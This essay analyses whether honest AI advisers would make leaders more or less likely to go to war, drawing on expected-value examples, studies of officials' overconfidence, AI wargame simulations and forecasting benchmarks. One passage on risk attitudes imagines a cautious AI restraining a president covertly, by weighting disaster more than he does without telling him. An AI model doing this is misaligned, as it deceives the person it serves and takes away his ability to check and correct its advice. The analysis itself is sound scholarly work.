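# Would accurate AI risk assessments restrain leaders or embolden them?

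## What would have to be true for an AI adviser to restrain a leader?

A government considering war asks its officials for a risk assessment, which describes what may follow from an action, how likely each outcome is and what losses it would bring. Intelligence agencies, general staffs and foreign ministries have long supplied these assessments. AI systems now contribute to them, mostly by helping to collect and analyse intelligence, and scholars of international security have begun to ask how leaders will behave once such systems advise them directly on whether to attack. Some expect leaders to become bolder, while others expect them to become more careful, because they think many wars begin with a misjudgment that a good enough adviser would expose in time.

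Suppose a president is deciding whether to seize a disputed province, and he has a faithful AI delegate, meaning an AI system that advises or acts for one leader, pursues that leader's aims and reports honestly to them. The delegate does not flatter him or secretly prefer peace, so it can restrain him only by appealing to what he himself wants. Real systems fall short of this ideal in many ways, but the ideal isolates the question of whether hearing the truth from a loyal adviser would stop him.

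A president who trusts a capable AI delegate may take more risks. If it can find the weak point in the enemy's defences, plan the campaign and manage whatever goes wrong, he may feel confident enough to attempt things he would otherwise leave alone. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, warn that a better understanding of the strategic environment can "encourage adventurism by supporting confidence that victory can be achieved". A Brookings analysis, *Artificial Intelligence, International Security, and the Risk of War*, compares this with Germany in 1914, whose leaders had convinced themselves that the Schlieffen Plan, a scheme for beating France quickly and then turning on Russia, would bring rapid conquest. AI might give a leader the same impression, for instance by suggesting a quick way to destroy the enemy's leadership. Even accurate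 advice could have this effect, because war becomes more attractive if an honest adviser finds a way to raise the odds of victory from 40% to 60%.

The counter-case accepts that the president will trust the delegate but disputes that this trust would embolden him. An honest delegate would trace escalation paths (sequences of moves and countermoves by which a limited action grows into a larger war) that nobody in the room had noticed, argue against the favoured plan when the odds were poor, and correct the president's inflated idea of his chances. The more he trusted it, the harder he would find it to dismiss its warnings. In *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, the military ethicist Neil Renic (2026) grants that systems without grievances, passions or groupthink might help leaders to recognise wars they cannot win and stay out of them, though he ultimately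 rejects this hope.

Spelled out, the counter-case rests on five premises:

1. Leaders err towards attack. Left to themselves, they overrate their chances or underrate the costs more often than the reverse.
2. The AI's assessment is more accurate than theirs.
3. Correcting the error makes attack look worse, and by enough to change the choice.
4. The leader hears the correction and believes it.
5. The leader acts on it.

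The argument needs all five premises to hold. If each held four times in five, given the ones before it, all five would hold together about one time in three. The following sections each test one or more of the premises, starting with the record of overconfidence among officials and ending with what leaders do about advice they believe but dislike.

### Where the existing literature stands

Most writing on military AI concerns weapons and targeting. Much of the work on the earlier decision of whether to fight at all comes from a project that Toni Erskine led at the Australian National University from 2022 to 2025, funded by Australia's Department of Defence. The project held two workshops and produced two special issues of academic journals, which Renic calls rare exceptions to a general neglect. *Computer says, "war"?* (Erskine and Miller, 2026), which introduces the second issue, describes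 two ways AI could enter the decision. Automated defences could start a war by themselves, for example if underwater drones from two navies collide in an unplanned exchange. Or decision-support systems could give forecasts and recommendations to humans who keep the final say. The counter-case concerns only decision support, because no leader makes the decision when an automated defence starts a war.

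Erskine and Miller are mostly worried about AI advisers. They expect "automation bias", the human tendency to accept what a computer produces, to dull leaders' own judgment, and they note that AI could make leaders more confident in nuclear advantages that they might then wish to exploit. They also reject the premise that AI assessments would be accurate. They argue that large language models don't seek truth but predict the next symbol in a series, so "they always make things up", sometimes in ways that happen to match reality. That is an arguable description of how a model produces a sentence, but it doesn't settle how often the sentence is right. Anyone can score a forecast against events, whatever produced it, and Pruet and colleagues report that AI now forecasts world events about as accurately as experts do. OpenAI has a commercial interest in that finding because it sells such systems.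 Matching experts is a weaker result than beating them, but the opposing case only requires the AI to forecast better than the president.

Their point about bureaucracy seems harder to answer. The United States has 18 intelligence organisations, many of them rivals, and each may build its own system. A president could then receive several conflicting machine assessments and be free to believe the one he likes.

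In a more optimistic brief from the same project, included in Erskine's policy report *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (2025), Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes argue that AI could help leaders in a nuclear crisis see that an adversary is acting out of fear. Their examples are the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 and Able Archer, the NATO exercise that alarmed Soviet leaders in 1983. These are thought experiments, so they show how this might work but don't establish that it would. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, suggests that optimists and pessimists may be right at different times. Users tend to overrate a technology when it is new and may underrate it later. Early on, a president would probably believe his delegate's warning, but he would believe a mistaken go-ahead just as readily. Later, he might dismiss a sound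 warning.

### A rule for deciding

A little arithmetic shows what the premise about correction demands. Say that everything in dispute is worth 100 to the president and that he already holds 45 of it. If he fights and wins, he takes the whole. If he loses, he keeps nothing. Fighting costs him *c* either way. With a chance *p* of winning, war is worth on average

100 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) − *c* = 100*p* − *c*,

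and he attacks if this exceeds the 45 he has.

Suppose a president is considering a war over a prize worth 100. Fighting would cost him 10, and he believes he has a 70% chance of winning. War then looks worth 60, more than he already holds, so he attacks. But his true chance is 50%, which makes war worth 40, less than he holds. If an AI adviser convinced him of the true chance, he would not attack, even though his aims hadn't changed.

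The tipping point in this case is a 55% chance of victory, where war is worth exactly 45. Correcting the leader's estimate changes his decision only if it moves the estimate past 55%, which it can do from above or below.

| He believes | The truth | War looks worth | War is worth | Effect of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 60 | 40 | He holds back instead of attacking |
| 90% | 60% | 80 | 50 | He attacks anyway |
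| 50% | 60% | 40 | 50 | He attacks instead of holding back |

The president in the middle row learns that he overrated his chances by 30 points, but his decision doesn't change. The president in the bottom row learns that he underrated his chances, and he goes to war. So an accurate delegate doesn't inherently favour peace. It restrains leaders on balance only if their errors mostly push them towards attacking, which is why the counter-case depends so heavily on its claim about overconfidence. Renic believes that they do, and that belligerents have always overestimated their prospects of victory and underestimated its toll. But he also recalls that in February 2022 both Russian and Western experts expected Russia to overwhelm Ukraine quickly. An accurate adviser would have counselled Moscow against invading, but it would also have made the case for resistance to Kyiv.

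The tipping point also depends on how much the leader stands to lose. If the president held only 20, he would attack at any chance of winning above 30%, so learning that his odds were 50% and not 70% would not change his decision. A correction like this is more likely to restrain a leader who is fairly content than one with a grievance.

The rule ignores the possibility that the other side makes an offer or has its own adviser, which would turn the decision into a bargaining problem. It also assumes that the president cares only about averages. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, points out that an expected value is not enough to guide a risk-averse decision-maker, who gives more weight to the extremes. If the chance of victory is 70%, the war above has a 70% chance of ending with 90 and a 30% chance of ending with −10. Suppose the president values each outcome at the square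 root of its distance above the worst one. Victory is then worth 10, defeat 0 and the status quo about 7.4, the square root of 55. War is worth 7 on average, so he does not go to war even though he believes the inflated odds. A president who expects to lose office unless he wins something might instead go to war at a 50% chance of victory.

For this reason Paté-Cornell asks that an AI's attitude to risk match that of the person it advises, and that the AI be transparent enough for someone to check. Otherwise a cautious AI could restrain a bold president unfaithfully, by giving disaster more weight than he does without telling him. That might be good for the world, but the restraint would come from the AI's attitude to risk and not from the accuracy of its forecasts.

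### What "accurate" covers

People who say that an AI adviser would be accurate may mean that it would give correct probabilities, list every possible outcome, or judge well what matters. An adviser can do one of these very well and still be useless at another.

The usual test of probabilities is calibration, meaning that things called 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. (Horowitz uses "calibration" for the match between people's trust in a technology and its real quality.) Nobody can tell from one war whether 50% was the right number, because the president either wins or loses. That takes many forecasts, and no leader fights enough wars to supply them, so a delegate would have to build its record on other questions.

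*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981), a founding paper of risk analysis, treats a probability as a measure of knowledge. It quotes the physicist E. T. Jaynes to the effect that two reasoners with the same knowledge must assign the same number. On that reading, the "true" 50% chance of winning a war that will happen once is the figure that all the obtainable evidence supports. The paper's example is a man in Los Angeles who didn't know that someone had put a rattlesnake in his mailbox. If asked whether reaching in was risky, he would have said no. He may well have been perfectly calibrated about mailboxes in general, but he was still in danger because he didn't know about the snake.

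Kaplan and Garrick define a risk assessment as an answer to what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. If nobody has thought of an escalation path, nobody estimates its likelihood, and in practice the leader treats it as impossible. Suppose the president's 70% estimate of victory is correct this time, but he has overlooked a one-in-ten chance that a neighbouring power joins the war, which would add a loss of 200 for him. Including that chance lowers the expected value of the war from 60 to 40, so he should hold back even though his estimate of victory was right.

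No list of possible outcomes is ever complete. Critics of a well-known study of nuclear reactor safety worried about accidents its analysts had not imagined. Kaplan and Garrick answer that one can add a category called "other" and ask what probability it deserves, given that nothing in it has happened yet. They add that the objection applies to every option, including not building the reactor. Waiting can also lead to outcomes no one imagined, so an adviser cannot count unknown outcomes only against attacking. It would also have to argue that surprises are more likely or worse once fighting starts, which seems plausible for most wars.

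Kaplan and Garrick also count awareness as a safeguard, since a hole in the road is less dangerous to a driver who knows about it. The counter-case relies on this, but that driver usually steers round the hole and carries on. Similarly, a leader who is shown how a war could escalate may decide against it, or may find a way to prevent the escalation and attack anyway. If the president can buy off the neighbouring power for 5, the war is worth 55 again and he attacks.

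The leader decides what matters. In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) separate prediction, which fills in missing information, from judgment, which specifies what each outcome is worth. They expect machines to do well where data are plentiful and goals are clear, as in logistics, and humans to keep the advantage in strategy and command, where data are scarce and goals are unclear. Their account of machine prediction predates today's models and is out of date, but the distinction still holds. In the president's sum, the chance of winning is a prediction, while the 100 and the 45 are judgments. So is much of the cost, because someone has to decide how heavily to count dead soldiers. If winning the province is worth 120 to him, war at the true odds is worth 50, so he attacks even with an accurate assessment, and a faithful delegate has no error to correct.

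Renic presses this point furthest. He argues that military success has no universal scale. For Ukraine it could mean retaking Crimea, recovering the land lost since 2022, or surviving as an independent state, and the odds differ for each. His other example is Libya in 2011, where NATO's victory over the Gaddafi regime was never in doubt. An AI system would have confirmed this, but the country fell apart after the victory. Renic concludes that how much to sacrifice for a just peace is a moral and political question, not a technical one. The Libyan case supports him only in part. An assessment that covered the aftermath could have estimated the probability that the state would collapse. But no forecast could determine how much that collapse should have weighed against removing Gaddafi, and a government that cared only about removing him could have read the full assessment and gone ahead.

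## How overconfident are the people who decide on war?

The counter-case depends on leaders erring towards attack, and the usual reason for thinking they do is that people in power are overconfident. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) tested officials on a larger scale than any earlier study. Between 2015 and 2023, Friedman surveyed 1,894 of them at the US National War College, the Canadian Forces College, the NATO Defense College and the Norwegian Defence Intelligence School, which teach officers at about the stage when they become colonels. The officials came from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Nearly three-quarters were serving military, and the rest were civilians from foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and similar bodies. In most cohorts over 90% took part, so the respondents weren't a self-selected few.

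Each official estimated how likely each of 30 to 40 statements was to be true. Most statements concerned the present, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. A smaller set were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022. Friedman collected 63,130 judgments and graded the numerical ones with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, counted as 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. An official who gives 90% to a true statement scores (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01, and one who gives 90% to a false statement scores 0.81. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25.

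Statements that officials gave a 90% chance were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Even when officials were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average score was 0.280 (lower is better), and 68% of them did worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% to every question. They had some knowledge, since the statements they rated as more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out its benefit. 96% would have improved their scores by being less sure of every answer.

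Other groups are overconfident too. Friedman compares officials with volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, and with people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

| Stated chance | How often true: officials | Good Judgment Project | Mechanical Turk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55% | 75% | 55% |
| 95% | 62% | 85% | 55% |

The Mechanical Turk column is the fairer comparison because its respondents took the same survey as one of the War College cohorts, while the tournament used different questions. According to Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials*, Friedman has found similar biases in undergraduates, master's students and financial professionals.

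The gap between confidence and accuracy depends partly on what a survey asks. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard–easy effect. Friedman got similar results from virtually any subset of his questions, so one odd batch probably doesn't explain them. But his results don't show that a colonel who is 90% sure of something in his own job is right only 57% of the time. The bias was even larger for forecasts, though those questions may have been harder. Forcing people to use numbers didn't cause the bias either. When some officials answered in words instead, 32% of the statements they called "almost certain" were false.

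Friedman presents this as evidence about intuition, because people put less effort into a survey than into a real decision. He thinks intuition matters anyway, since first impressions anchor later analysis and senior people often have little else to go on. His example is the George W. Bush administration, whose senior members made little systematic study of the long-term risks before invading Iraq and assumed that American forces could easily stabilise the country.

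### What two minutes of training did

Friedman also tried to correct this overconfidence. At the start of the survey, 689 randomly chosen officials spent an average of two minutes on a short explanation and a chart showing that earlier participants had been far too sure of themselves. Their Brier scores (lower is better) averaged 0.274, against 0.291 for the 643 officials who had not read the explanation, and 91% of the improvement came from their being less certain.

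That is a good improvement for two minutes of training, though Friedman warns that such exercises may only prime people temporarily. The trained officials still did worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. An AI adviser could help by telling officials to be less sure, but so could a short printed warning. To help much more, the adviser would have to identify which of their judgments were wrong.

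### A lean towards yes

The officials were also more inclined to believe false statements than to reject true ones. To check that his wording hadn't caused this, Friedman asked half of a group whether Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half whether ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two halves' average probability estimates should add up to 100%. Across 280 questions, the sums averaged 110%, and 244 exceeded 100%. Being shown one version of a statement rather than its opposite thus raised people's estimates of it by about five percentage points, perhaps because people find it easier to imagine how something might be true than how it might be false.

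In a war council, the effect would depend on who frames the question. Officials will probably overrate whichever outcome the president asks about, whether that is the invasion's success or its failure. Leaders weighing a plan they like presumably ask about success more often. The same bias can exaggerate threats, which also makes attack look better. In 2002 American analysts concentrated on whether Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to build centrifuges for enriching uranium, but the tubes were for conventional rockets. Friedman's remedy is to weigh several explanations at once. A faithful delegate could do this without being asked, but five points is a small correction. It would restrain the president in the earlier example, who attacks above 55%, only if his initial estimate was just above that threshold.

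### Overprecision and over-optimism

"Overconfidence" covers two errors that have different effects on war. Overprecision is being too sure of one's judgments, whether hopeful or pessimistic, while over-optimism is overrating one's own chance of success. A general who is wrongly certain of defeat is overprecise but not over-optimistic. Friedman measured overprecision. He asked mostly about facts in the world and did not compare officials' hopes for their own plans with the results.

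Correcting overprecision moves estimates towards the middle. Friedman advises officials to treat a 90% chance as closer to 60% and a 10% chance as closer to 40%, which would make a confident leader less hopeful and a despairing one more so. Suppose the president in the earlier example, who gives up 10 to fight for a prize worth 100, makes the same errors as the people in the survey. When he estimates a 90% chance of winning, the true chance is 57%, and when he estimates 10%, it is 32%.

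A leader who already holds 70% of the prize attacks only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 80%. He goes to war if he believes his chance is 90%, but stays at peace if an adviser corrects his estimate to 57%. If he holds only 20% of the prize, he attacks when he thinks his chance is above 30%, so correcting his estimate from 10% to 32% leads him to attack. If he holds 45%, he attacks when he thinks his chance is above 55%, so correcting his estimate from 90% to 57% doesn't quite prevent the war.

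Correcting overprecision therefore restrains leaders who want to be nearly sure of winning before they fight, but it can embolden leaders who would fight even with poor odds. Friedman expects overconfidence to make the world less stable because leaders will underestimate the risks of their policies. He notes that some actions are worth taking only if they are almost certain to succeed. His argument applies better to a contented government than to an aggrieved one that has almost given up hope of winning by force.

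Costs may be an exception to this symmetry. A war can't cost less than nothing, but it can cost many times what the planners expect. So if a leader is too sure that a war will be short and cheap, widening his range of possible costs will usually raise the average cost he expects. Friedman's survey didn't test this because it asked about true-or-false statements, not quantities.

### Does optimism go with attacking?

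Over-optimism, unlike overprecision, pushes a leader only towards attack. The evidence for this effect comes largely from historical case studies, where many other causes were also at work, and from a few experiments. In 2006 Dominic Johnson and colleagues published an experiment in which people played political leaders in a dispute, competing in computer wargames. The men, but not the women, overrated their chances of success, and the more players overrated them, the likelier they were to attack. This fits the counter-case well, but the dispute was stylised and the players weren't leaders. In *Dead Certain*, Johnson, McDermott and colleagues (2012) concede another weakness, that people in a competitive game may try to win it instead of choosing the policy they think best.

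Their follow-up therefore used situations closer to real policy. They gave 130 men at the University of California at Santa Barbara, mostly students, three crises to handle as US president: a hijacked airliner, a Taliban resurgence in Afghanistan and a possible coup against a socialist leader in Latin America. In each, the men chose between some form of concession, negotiation and attack, then rated from 0 to 10 how likely their choice was to succeed. They chose attack about a third of the time. More confident men tended to choose more aggressive policies, but the correlation was only 0.19, where 1 would mean the two rankings agreed perfectly. In the hijacking it was 0.07, too small to distinguish from chance. Conservative ideology predicted aggression better, at 0.31, and the link between confidence and aggression almost disappeared among Democrats alone or Republicans alone.

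Even a strong correlation would be hard to interpret. Anyone who follows the president's rule attacks only if he thinks the odds are good enough, so attackers will be more confident than other people even if everyone's estimates are perfect. Johnson and colleagues reject a version of this explanation, in which people want more confidence before choosing a costly option, partly because Republicans were usually more confident than Democrats who had picked the same policy. But none of those differences was statistically significant, so the explanation remains possible. The crises were also invented, so there is no way to tell whether a participant was too confident. The 2006 wargame was artificial, but it did measure excess confidence, so it is the more important of the two experiments for the counter-case.

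However, accurate assessments may restrain leaders even if leaders are not over-optimistic on average. Suppose many presidents each have a 50% chance of winning a war, and each will attack only if they believe their chance is at least 55%. A third of them believe it is 30%, a third believe 50% and a third believe 70%. Their estimates are right on average, but only the last third attack, and all of them have overrated their chances. An adviser whom leaders consult only once they favour attacking will therefore advise many who are over-optimistic, and it can change their decisions only towards restraint. A delegate that advises on everything will also have to correct leaders who underrate their chances.

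### The case that officials are too cautious

Some scholars believe that security bureaucracies are too cautious. They argue that professional cultures discourage people from taking analytic risks, so leaders miss feasible opportunities to advance the country's interests. The best evidence for this view comes from a Canadian study. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 real forecasts about the Middle East and Africa, made by 15 government analysts between 2005 and 2011. The forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, and their average Brier score was 0.074. When the analysts were miscalibrated, they were mostly underconfident. They were more underconfident on harder questions, which reverses the hard–easy effect, and on questions that mattered more to policymakers.

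Mandel and Barnes suggest that accountability explains this. Analysts have to defend their forecasts to managers and sceptical readers, whereas experts in academic studies usually know that nobody will trace errors back to them. Barnes directed the division whose work they were scoring, but outside experts judged the outcomes. Mandel and Barnes left out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because it wasn't clear what had happened, and a rough attempt to include these raised the average score only to 0.090.

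The gap between the Canadians' 0.074 and the 0.280 of Friedman's officials doesn't show that the Canadians were nearly four times better, because some of their forecasts must have been fairly easy. One gave a one-in-ten chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months, and most countries don't do that in most six-month periods. In the Canadian magazine Policy Options, Mandel was himself sceptical both of people who would declare an unambiguous victory for intelligence analysts over academic experts and of people who would explain the results away.

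Friedman replies that studies like this one are small and cover narrow groups, and that their results conflict. A study of 199 American judgments about nuclear proliferation found overconfidence that declined over time, and another of 99 forecasts by American analysts found errors in both directions. He also suggests that officials may be intuitively overconfident, but that their organisations curb the bias or even overcorrect it. This seems the most plausible way to reconcile the findings, because Canadian forecasts went through a manager, and often other experts, before reaching readers, while Friedman's officials each answered alone.

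If that is right, the effect of an AI delegate depends on whose judgment it replaces. Mandel and Barnes's correction to the Canadian forecasts turns a 75% chance into 90%. Suppose the president who holds 70 of the prize, and so attacks above 80%, has been relying on analysts like the Canadian ones. He would stay at peace if they estimated a 75% chance of victory, but go to war if a better-calibrated AI put it at 90%. The same correction turns a 25% chance into 10%, so accurate advice would also make bad odds look worse. But a delegate that replaced cautious staff work would restrain the president much less than one that corrected his own hunches.

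### From colonels to presidents

None of the people in these studies decides whether to go to war. Officers and analysts are promoted within an organisation, whereas most heads of government have to win a public contest or a struggle within a party. A politician who reached the top after experts said he would fail has some reason to distrust people who give him odds. Leaders may therefore be more over-optimistic than officers, but this is a guess based on how each group is selected.

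Experiments on other experienced people also find overconfidence. Hafner-Burton, Hughes and Victor reviewed this work in *The Cognitive Revolution and the Political Psychology of Elite Decision Making* and concluded that experience makes people more rational in most respects, but seems to make them more overconfident. Experienced people are less swayed by the fear of losses, for example, and may be better at anticipating opponents. But American football executives overrate the players they draft, and chess grandmasters overestimate how many moves they can recall. Research on nearly 5,000 experts in many fields found them too sure of how precise their estimates were. However, running a football team isn't much like running a country, and the same review stresses that skill transfers badly. Expert players of the board game Go barely beat novices at a similar game on the same board. Even a new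 president who has spent decades winning elections may have no experience judging wars.

Schub's *Are You Certain?* looks more directly at the people who decide. It covers 44 occasions, from the Eisenhower administration to the Ford administration, when the United States could have used force. Schub counted words that express uncertainty in about 850 declassified meeting records and memos to measure how much certainty presidents and their advisers expressed. State Department officials sounded less certain than others in the same crisis. Schub argues that certainty makes war less likely when the evidence justifies it, but can make war more likely when it doesn't. He expected unjustified certainty to be most common when diplomats had little part in the discussion or the president had no combat experience, and the link between certainty and conflict did vary significantly with both factors.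 The evidence comes from a small number of cases, and it is indirect because Schub inferred which judgments were too certain from who was involved, rather than checking each one against the truth.

Schub's later book, *Wars of Ignorance* (2025), explains why diplomats might matter. Leaders who sideline them lose the advisers who know most about an adversary's politics, such as its resolve and its unity at home. Such political factors are harder to judge than military strength, and not hearing about them can make leaders more confident. An AI delegate that got its information mainly from the armed forces could leave a president without the same political information.

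## What could an AI assessor show a leader that human advisers miss?

Suppose the United States is already at war with China, and its planners want to destroy a naval base on the Chinese island of Hainan with conventional weapons. Before approving the strike, the president asks how China would respond. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, imagines that an AI model might give him an answer like this:

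| China's response | Chance |
|---|---|
| Large-scale conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan | 68% |
| Nothing | 20% |
| A nuclear weapon on the American base in Guam | 10% |
| A nuclear strike on Hawaii | 2% |

Peters, who works at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, made up these figures to show what such a forecast could look like. To produce real ones, he writes, a model would need profiles of individual Chinese leaders and of how they make decisions. It would also need assumptions about their aims, current information on both sides' forces, and an estimate of how much each side thinks is at stake. Human analysts already disagree about most of these things, and an AI would need a source for them. Supporters of the counter-case still suggest several ways an AI could notice what the president's advisers had missed.

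### Playing the same crisis hundreds of times

Leo Keay has a language model play out a crisis hundreds of times, while a military staff may have time to do so once or twice. He describes the method in *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London. He gives the model a collection of military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, and requires it to weigh escalation against restraint before making any decision. He then varies the conditions, repeats the process and looks at the spread of outcomes. His scenarios include a conflict between the United States and China over Taiwan in 2030 and a wider conflict in 2035 that also involves Russia.

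Running a simulation many times helps to find rare escalation paths. If a crisis takes some disastrous turn in 1% of runs, three wargames have only a 3% chance of showing it, while 300 runs have a 95% chance. But if nothing in the model's training or in Keay's collection suggests that turn, the model won't produce it even in a million runs, and the president will be unprepared for it.

In the RUSI simulations, a side tended to turn to nuclear weapons when it was about to lose the conventional war in the region, well before its survival as a state was in doubt. For the Hainan strike, this means the nuclear danger grows as the American campaign succeeds. Advisers who think of nuclear weapons as the last resort of a collapsing state might relax as that danger rises.

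Keay's other results could restrain or embolden a leader. Decisive victories were rare, and most runs ended in stalemate, a pause or bargaining after severe damage, which is a reason to stay out of such a war. But nuclear use usually stayed limited and aimed at military targets, and a bold president might conclude that he could survive it.

Keay reports that his exercises with human players pointed to the same threshold for nuclear use. But he also drew on human exercises when he designed the simulations, so the two methods weren't independent and their agreement is weaker support. He says his goal is exploration, not prediction. If China uses a nuclear weapon in 10% of runs, that doesn't mean there is a 10% chance of it in reality. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, the method helps show what can happen, but not so much how likely it is.

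### Reading the strike as the enemy would

The president also needs to know how Chinese leaders would interpret the strike. If submarines carrying nuclear missiles used the Hainan base, those leaders might see a conventional attack on it as the start of an attempt to disarm them, even if the American planners only wanted to sink some ships. Holmes and Wheeler, whose thought experiments about the Cuban Missile Crisis came up earlier, think AI could help with this. According to Scimex's *Could AI help us navigate a nuclear missile crisis?*, a short summary of their paper, they argue that AI offers an unemotional perspective and can help people untangle an opponent's several motives. But they add that it can't experience fear or trust, so humans should keep control of the judgment.

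A machine may be able to predict what frightened people will do without feeling fear, just as doctors can predict the course of diseases they have never had. How well AI predicts the behavior of frightened leaders is an empirical question, and the crisis simulations described below give some early evidence.

Other scholars would use AI to check or sharpen commanders' intuition. In 30 interviews, current and former NATO commanders and senior staff officers said they relied heavily on professional judgment and intuition when planning. A 2023 US Army handbook allows a commander who is very short of time to have the staff develop only one course of action, and notes that this choice is often intuitive. An AI could work out several alternatives in the same time, taking account of terrain, weather and both sides' forces. It also would not get tired, whereas the advisers who met in the White House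 on 12 September 2001 had hardly slept.

Intuition is most reliable when people have practised on many similar cases and learned from their mistakes. No living commander has practised attacking a nuclear power's naval base, so a hunch about China's response deserves little trust. The AI has the same problem, because there are no records of past nuclear wars to learn from. It is much better at estimating how many aircraft the strike needs than how China's leaders would respond.

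This use of AI might also do little to restrain anyone. A system that ranks courses of action by how well they achieve the mission will help the president find a better way to attack, but it won't include calling off the attack unless somebody adds that option.

### A 12% chance of nuclear war, or an 88% chance of avoiding it

The two nuclear rows of the Hainan forecast add up to a 12% chance that China replies with a nuclear weapon. Two presidents could both read the forecast correctly and still make different decisions. One might decide that no naval base is worth that risk, while the other might order the strike because there is an 88% chance of no nuclear reply and a 20% chance of no reply at all.

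They may simply care about different things. Say that destroying the base is worth 100 to both of them, and that both count conventional attacks on Guam and Japan as a loss of 20. The first president counts a nuclear strike on Guam as a loss of 500 and one on Hawaii as a loss of 5,000, so his average loss is

0.68 × 20 + 0.10 × 500 + 0.02 × 5,000 = 163.6,

and he holds back. The second counts the nuclear strikes as losses of only 200 and 1,000. His average loss is 53.6, so he attacks. A more accurate forecast wouldn't necessarily bring them any closer, because their disagreement is about what Goldfarb and Lindsay call judgment.

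The same president might also react differently to "a 12% chance of nuclear war" and "an 88% chance of avoiding nuclear war" because of the wording alone. An honest delegate could guard against this by giving him both numbers. It should also give him the chance of nuclear war if he leaves the base alone, which isn't zero because the two countries are already fighting. If that chance is 1%, the strike adds eleven percentage points of risk, but if it is 10%, the strike adds only two.

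A president who finds 12% too high can also ask for a safer version of the strike. Peters proposes a similar use of AI for a commander whom the president has ordered to answer a Chinese nuclear attack with a nuclear strike. The AI would estimate which of several strike options was most likely to end the conflict, and which was most likely to provoke a full-scale nuclear response. Finding a safer option could prevent a catastrophe if the president was going to strike anyway. But if he was hesitating, and the AI found a version with a 4% chance of a nuclear reply, he might well decide to strike.

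### Could the forecasts themselves make a crisis worse?

Some scholars of nuclear strategy fear that AI forecasts would make crises more dangerous even if the systems worked as intended, partly because extreme scenarios would come to seem normal. Intelligence analysts have often avoided predicting unlikely disasters because most such predictions turn out wrong and embarrass them. Embarrassment wouldn't stop an AI from making these predictions. If it generates scenarios of nuclear exchanges over Hainan every day, planners may get used to the idea and write it into their doctrine.

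However, this worry concerns a side effect of something useful, since the AI in the counter-case is meant to raise possibilities that analysts are too embarrassed to mention. The effect on the president would probably depend on which disaster he kept seeing. Friedman's officials overestimated the chance that a statement was true, whichever version he gave them, and repeated simulations might have a similar effect. A president who overestimates the chance that China will answer his strike with a nuclear weapon becomes more careful. If he overestimates the chance that China will attack without provocation, he may want to strike first.

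A related fear is that AI would read ambiguous acts as hostile and report that reading with false certainty. In 2025 Iran answered American air strikes by attacking a US base in Qatar in a way that avoided casualties. Human analysts recognised this as restraint, but critics suggest that an AI might have recorded it simply as aggression. That is a guess, and the simulations below suggest that models sometimes misread rivals as more hostile than they are and sometimes as less. People under pressure also don't always accept an AI's confident advice. In a 2024 wargame about Taiwan hosted by the Carnegie Endowment, the players slowed down to examine the reasoning behind the AI's recommendations.

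The critics' remaining objection is that simulations affect the events they describe. They imagine a Taiwan crisis in 2028 in which an American system estimates an 82% chance of Chinese missile strikes within four days. American forces go on alert, a Chinese system classifies this as preparation for an attack, China readies its missiles, and the American estimate rises to 95%. Countries have frightened each other into mobilising without AI, but fast systems on both sides could speed this up.

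In that story the AI warns that the enemy is about to attack. The counter-case depends on a warning that the leader's own plan will go badly. If the president responds to the Hainan forecast by calling off the strike, China sees nothing alarming and the loop never starts. But he might go ahead with the strike and move his bombers off Guam first, because of the 10% risk to the island. China could take this as preparation for something bigger, and the 10% estimate would no longer be right. So the delegate has to forecast how China will react to the president's precautions as well as to the strike.

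A warning also can't be tested if the leader heeds it. If the president cancels the strike, nobody finds out whether the 12% was accurate, and his more aggressive advisers can say that he would have won if he had ignored the machine.

### How accurately AI forecasts world events

AI systems now have a very good record on ordinary forecasting questions about world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench test compares them with "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported that superforecasters were still modestly ahead of the best model, GPT-4.5, which had a Brier score of 0.101. By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached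 parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

The leading system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for up-to-date information, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to weigh their reasoning. It was also the first system to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms. These questions often concern one-off events and need more judgment than questions about share prices or economic statistics.

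Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this result. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest, but some of its criticisms are sound. The human forecasters made their predictions in July 2024 and hardly updated them. They also worked mostly alone, although superforecasters do better in teams. The Forecasting Research Institute accepts that its statistical adjustment for the old human forecasts becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round for autumn 2026.

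Good Judgment also points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given, so it may have done little more than copy them. Nobody has shown whether newer systems also copy the market. Copying is a good way to forecast an election, but there will never be a public market on China's response to a secret American strike plan.

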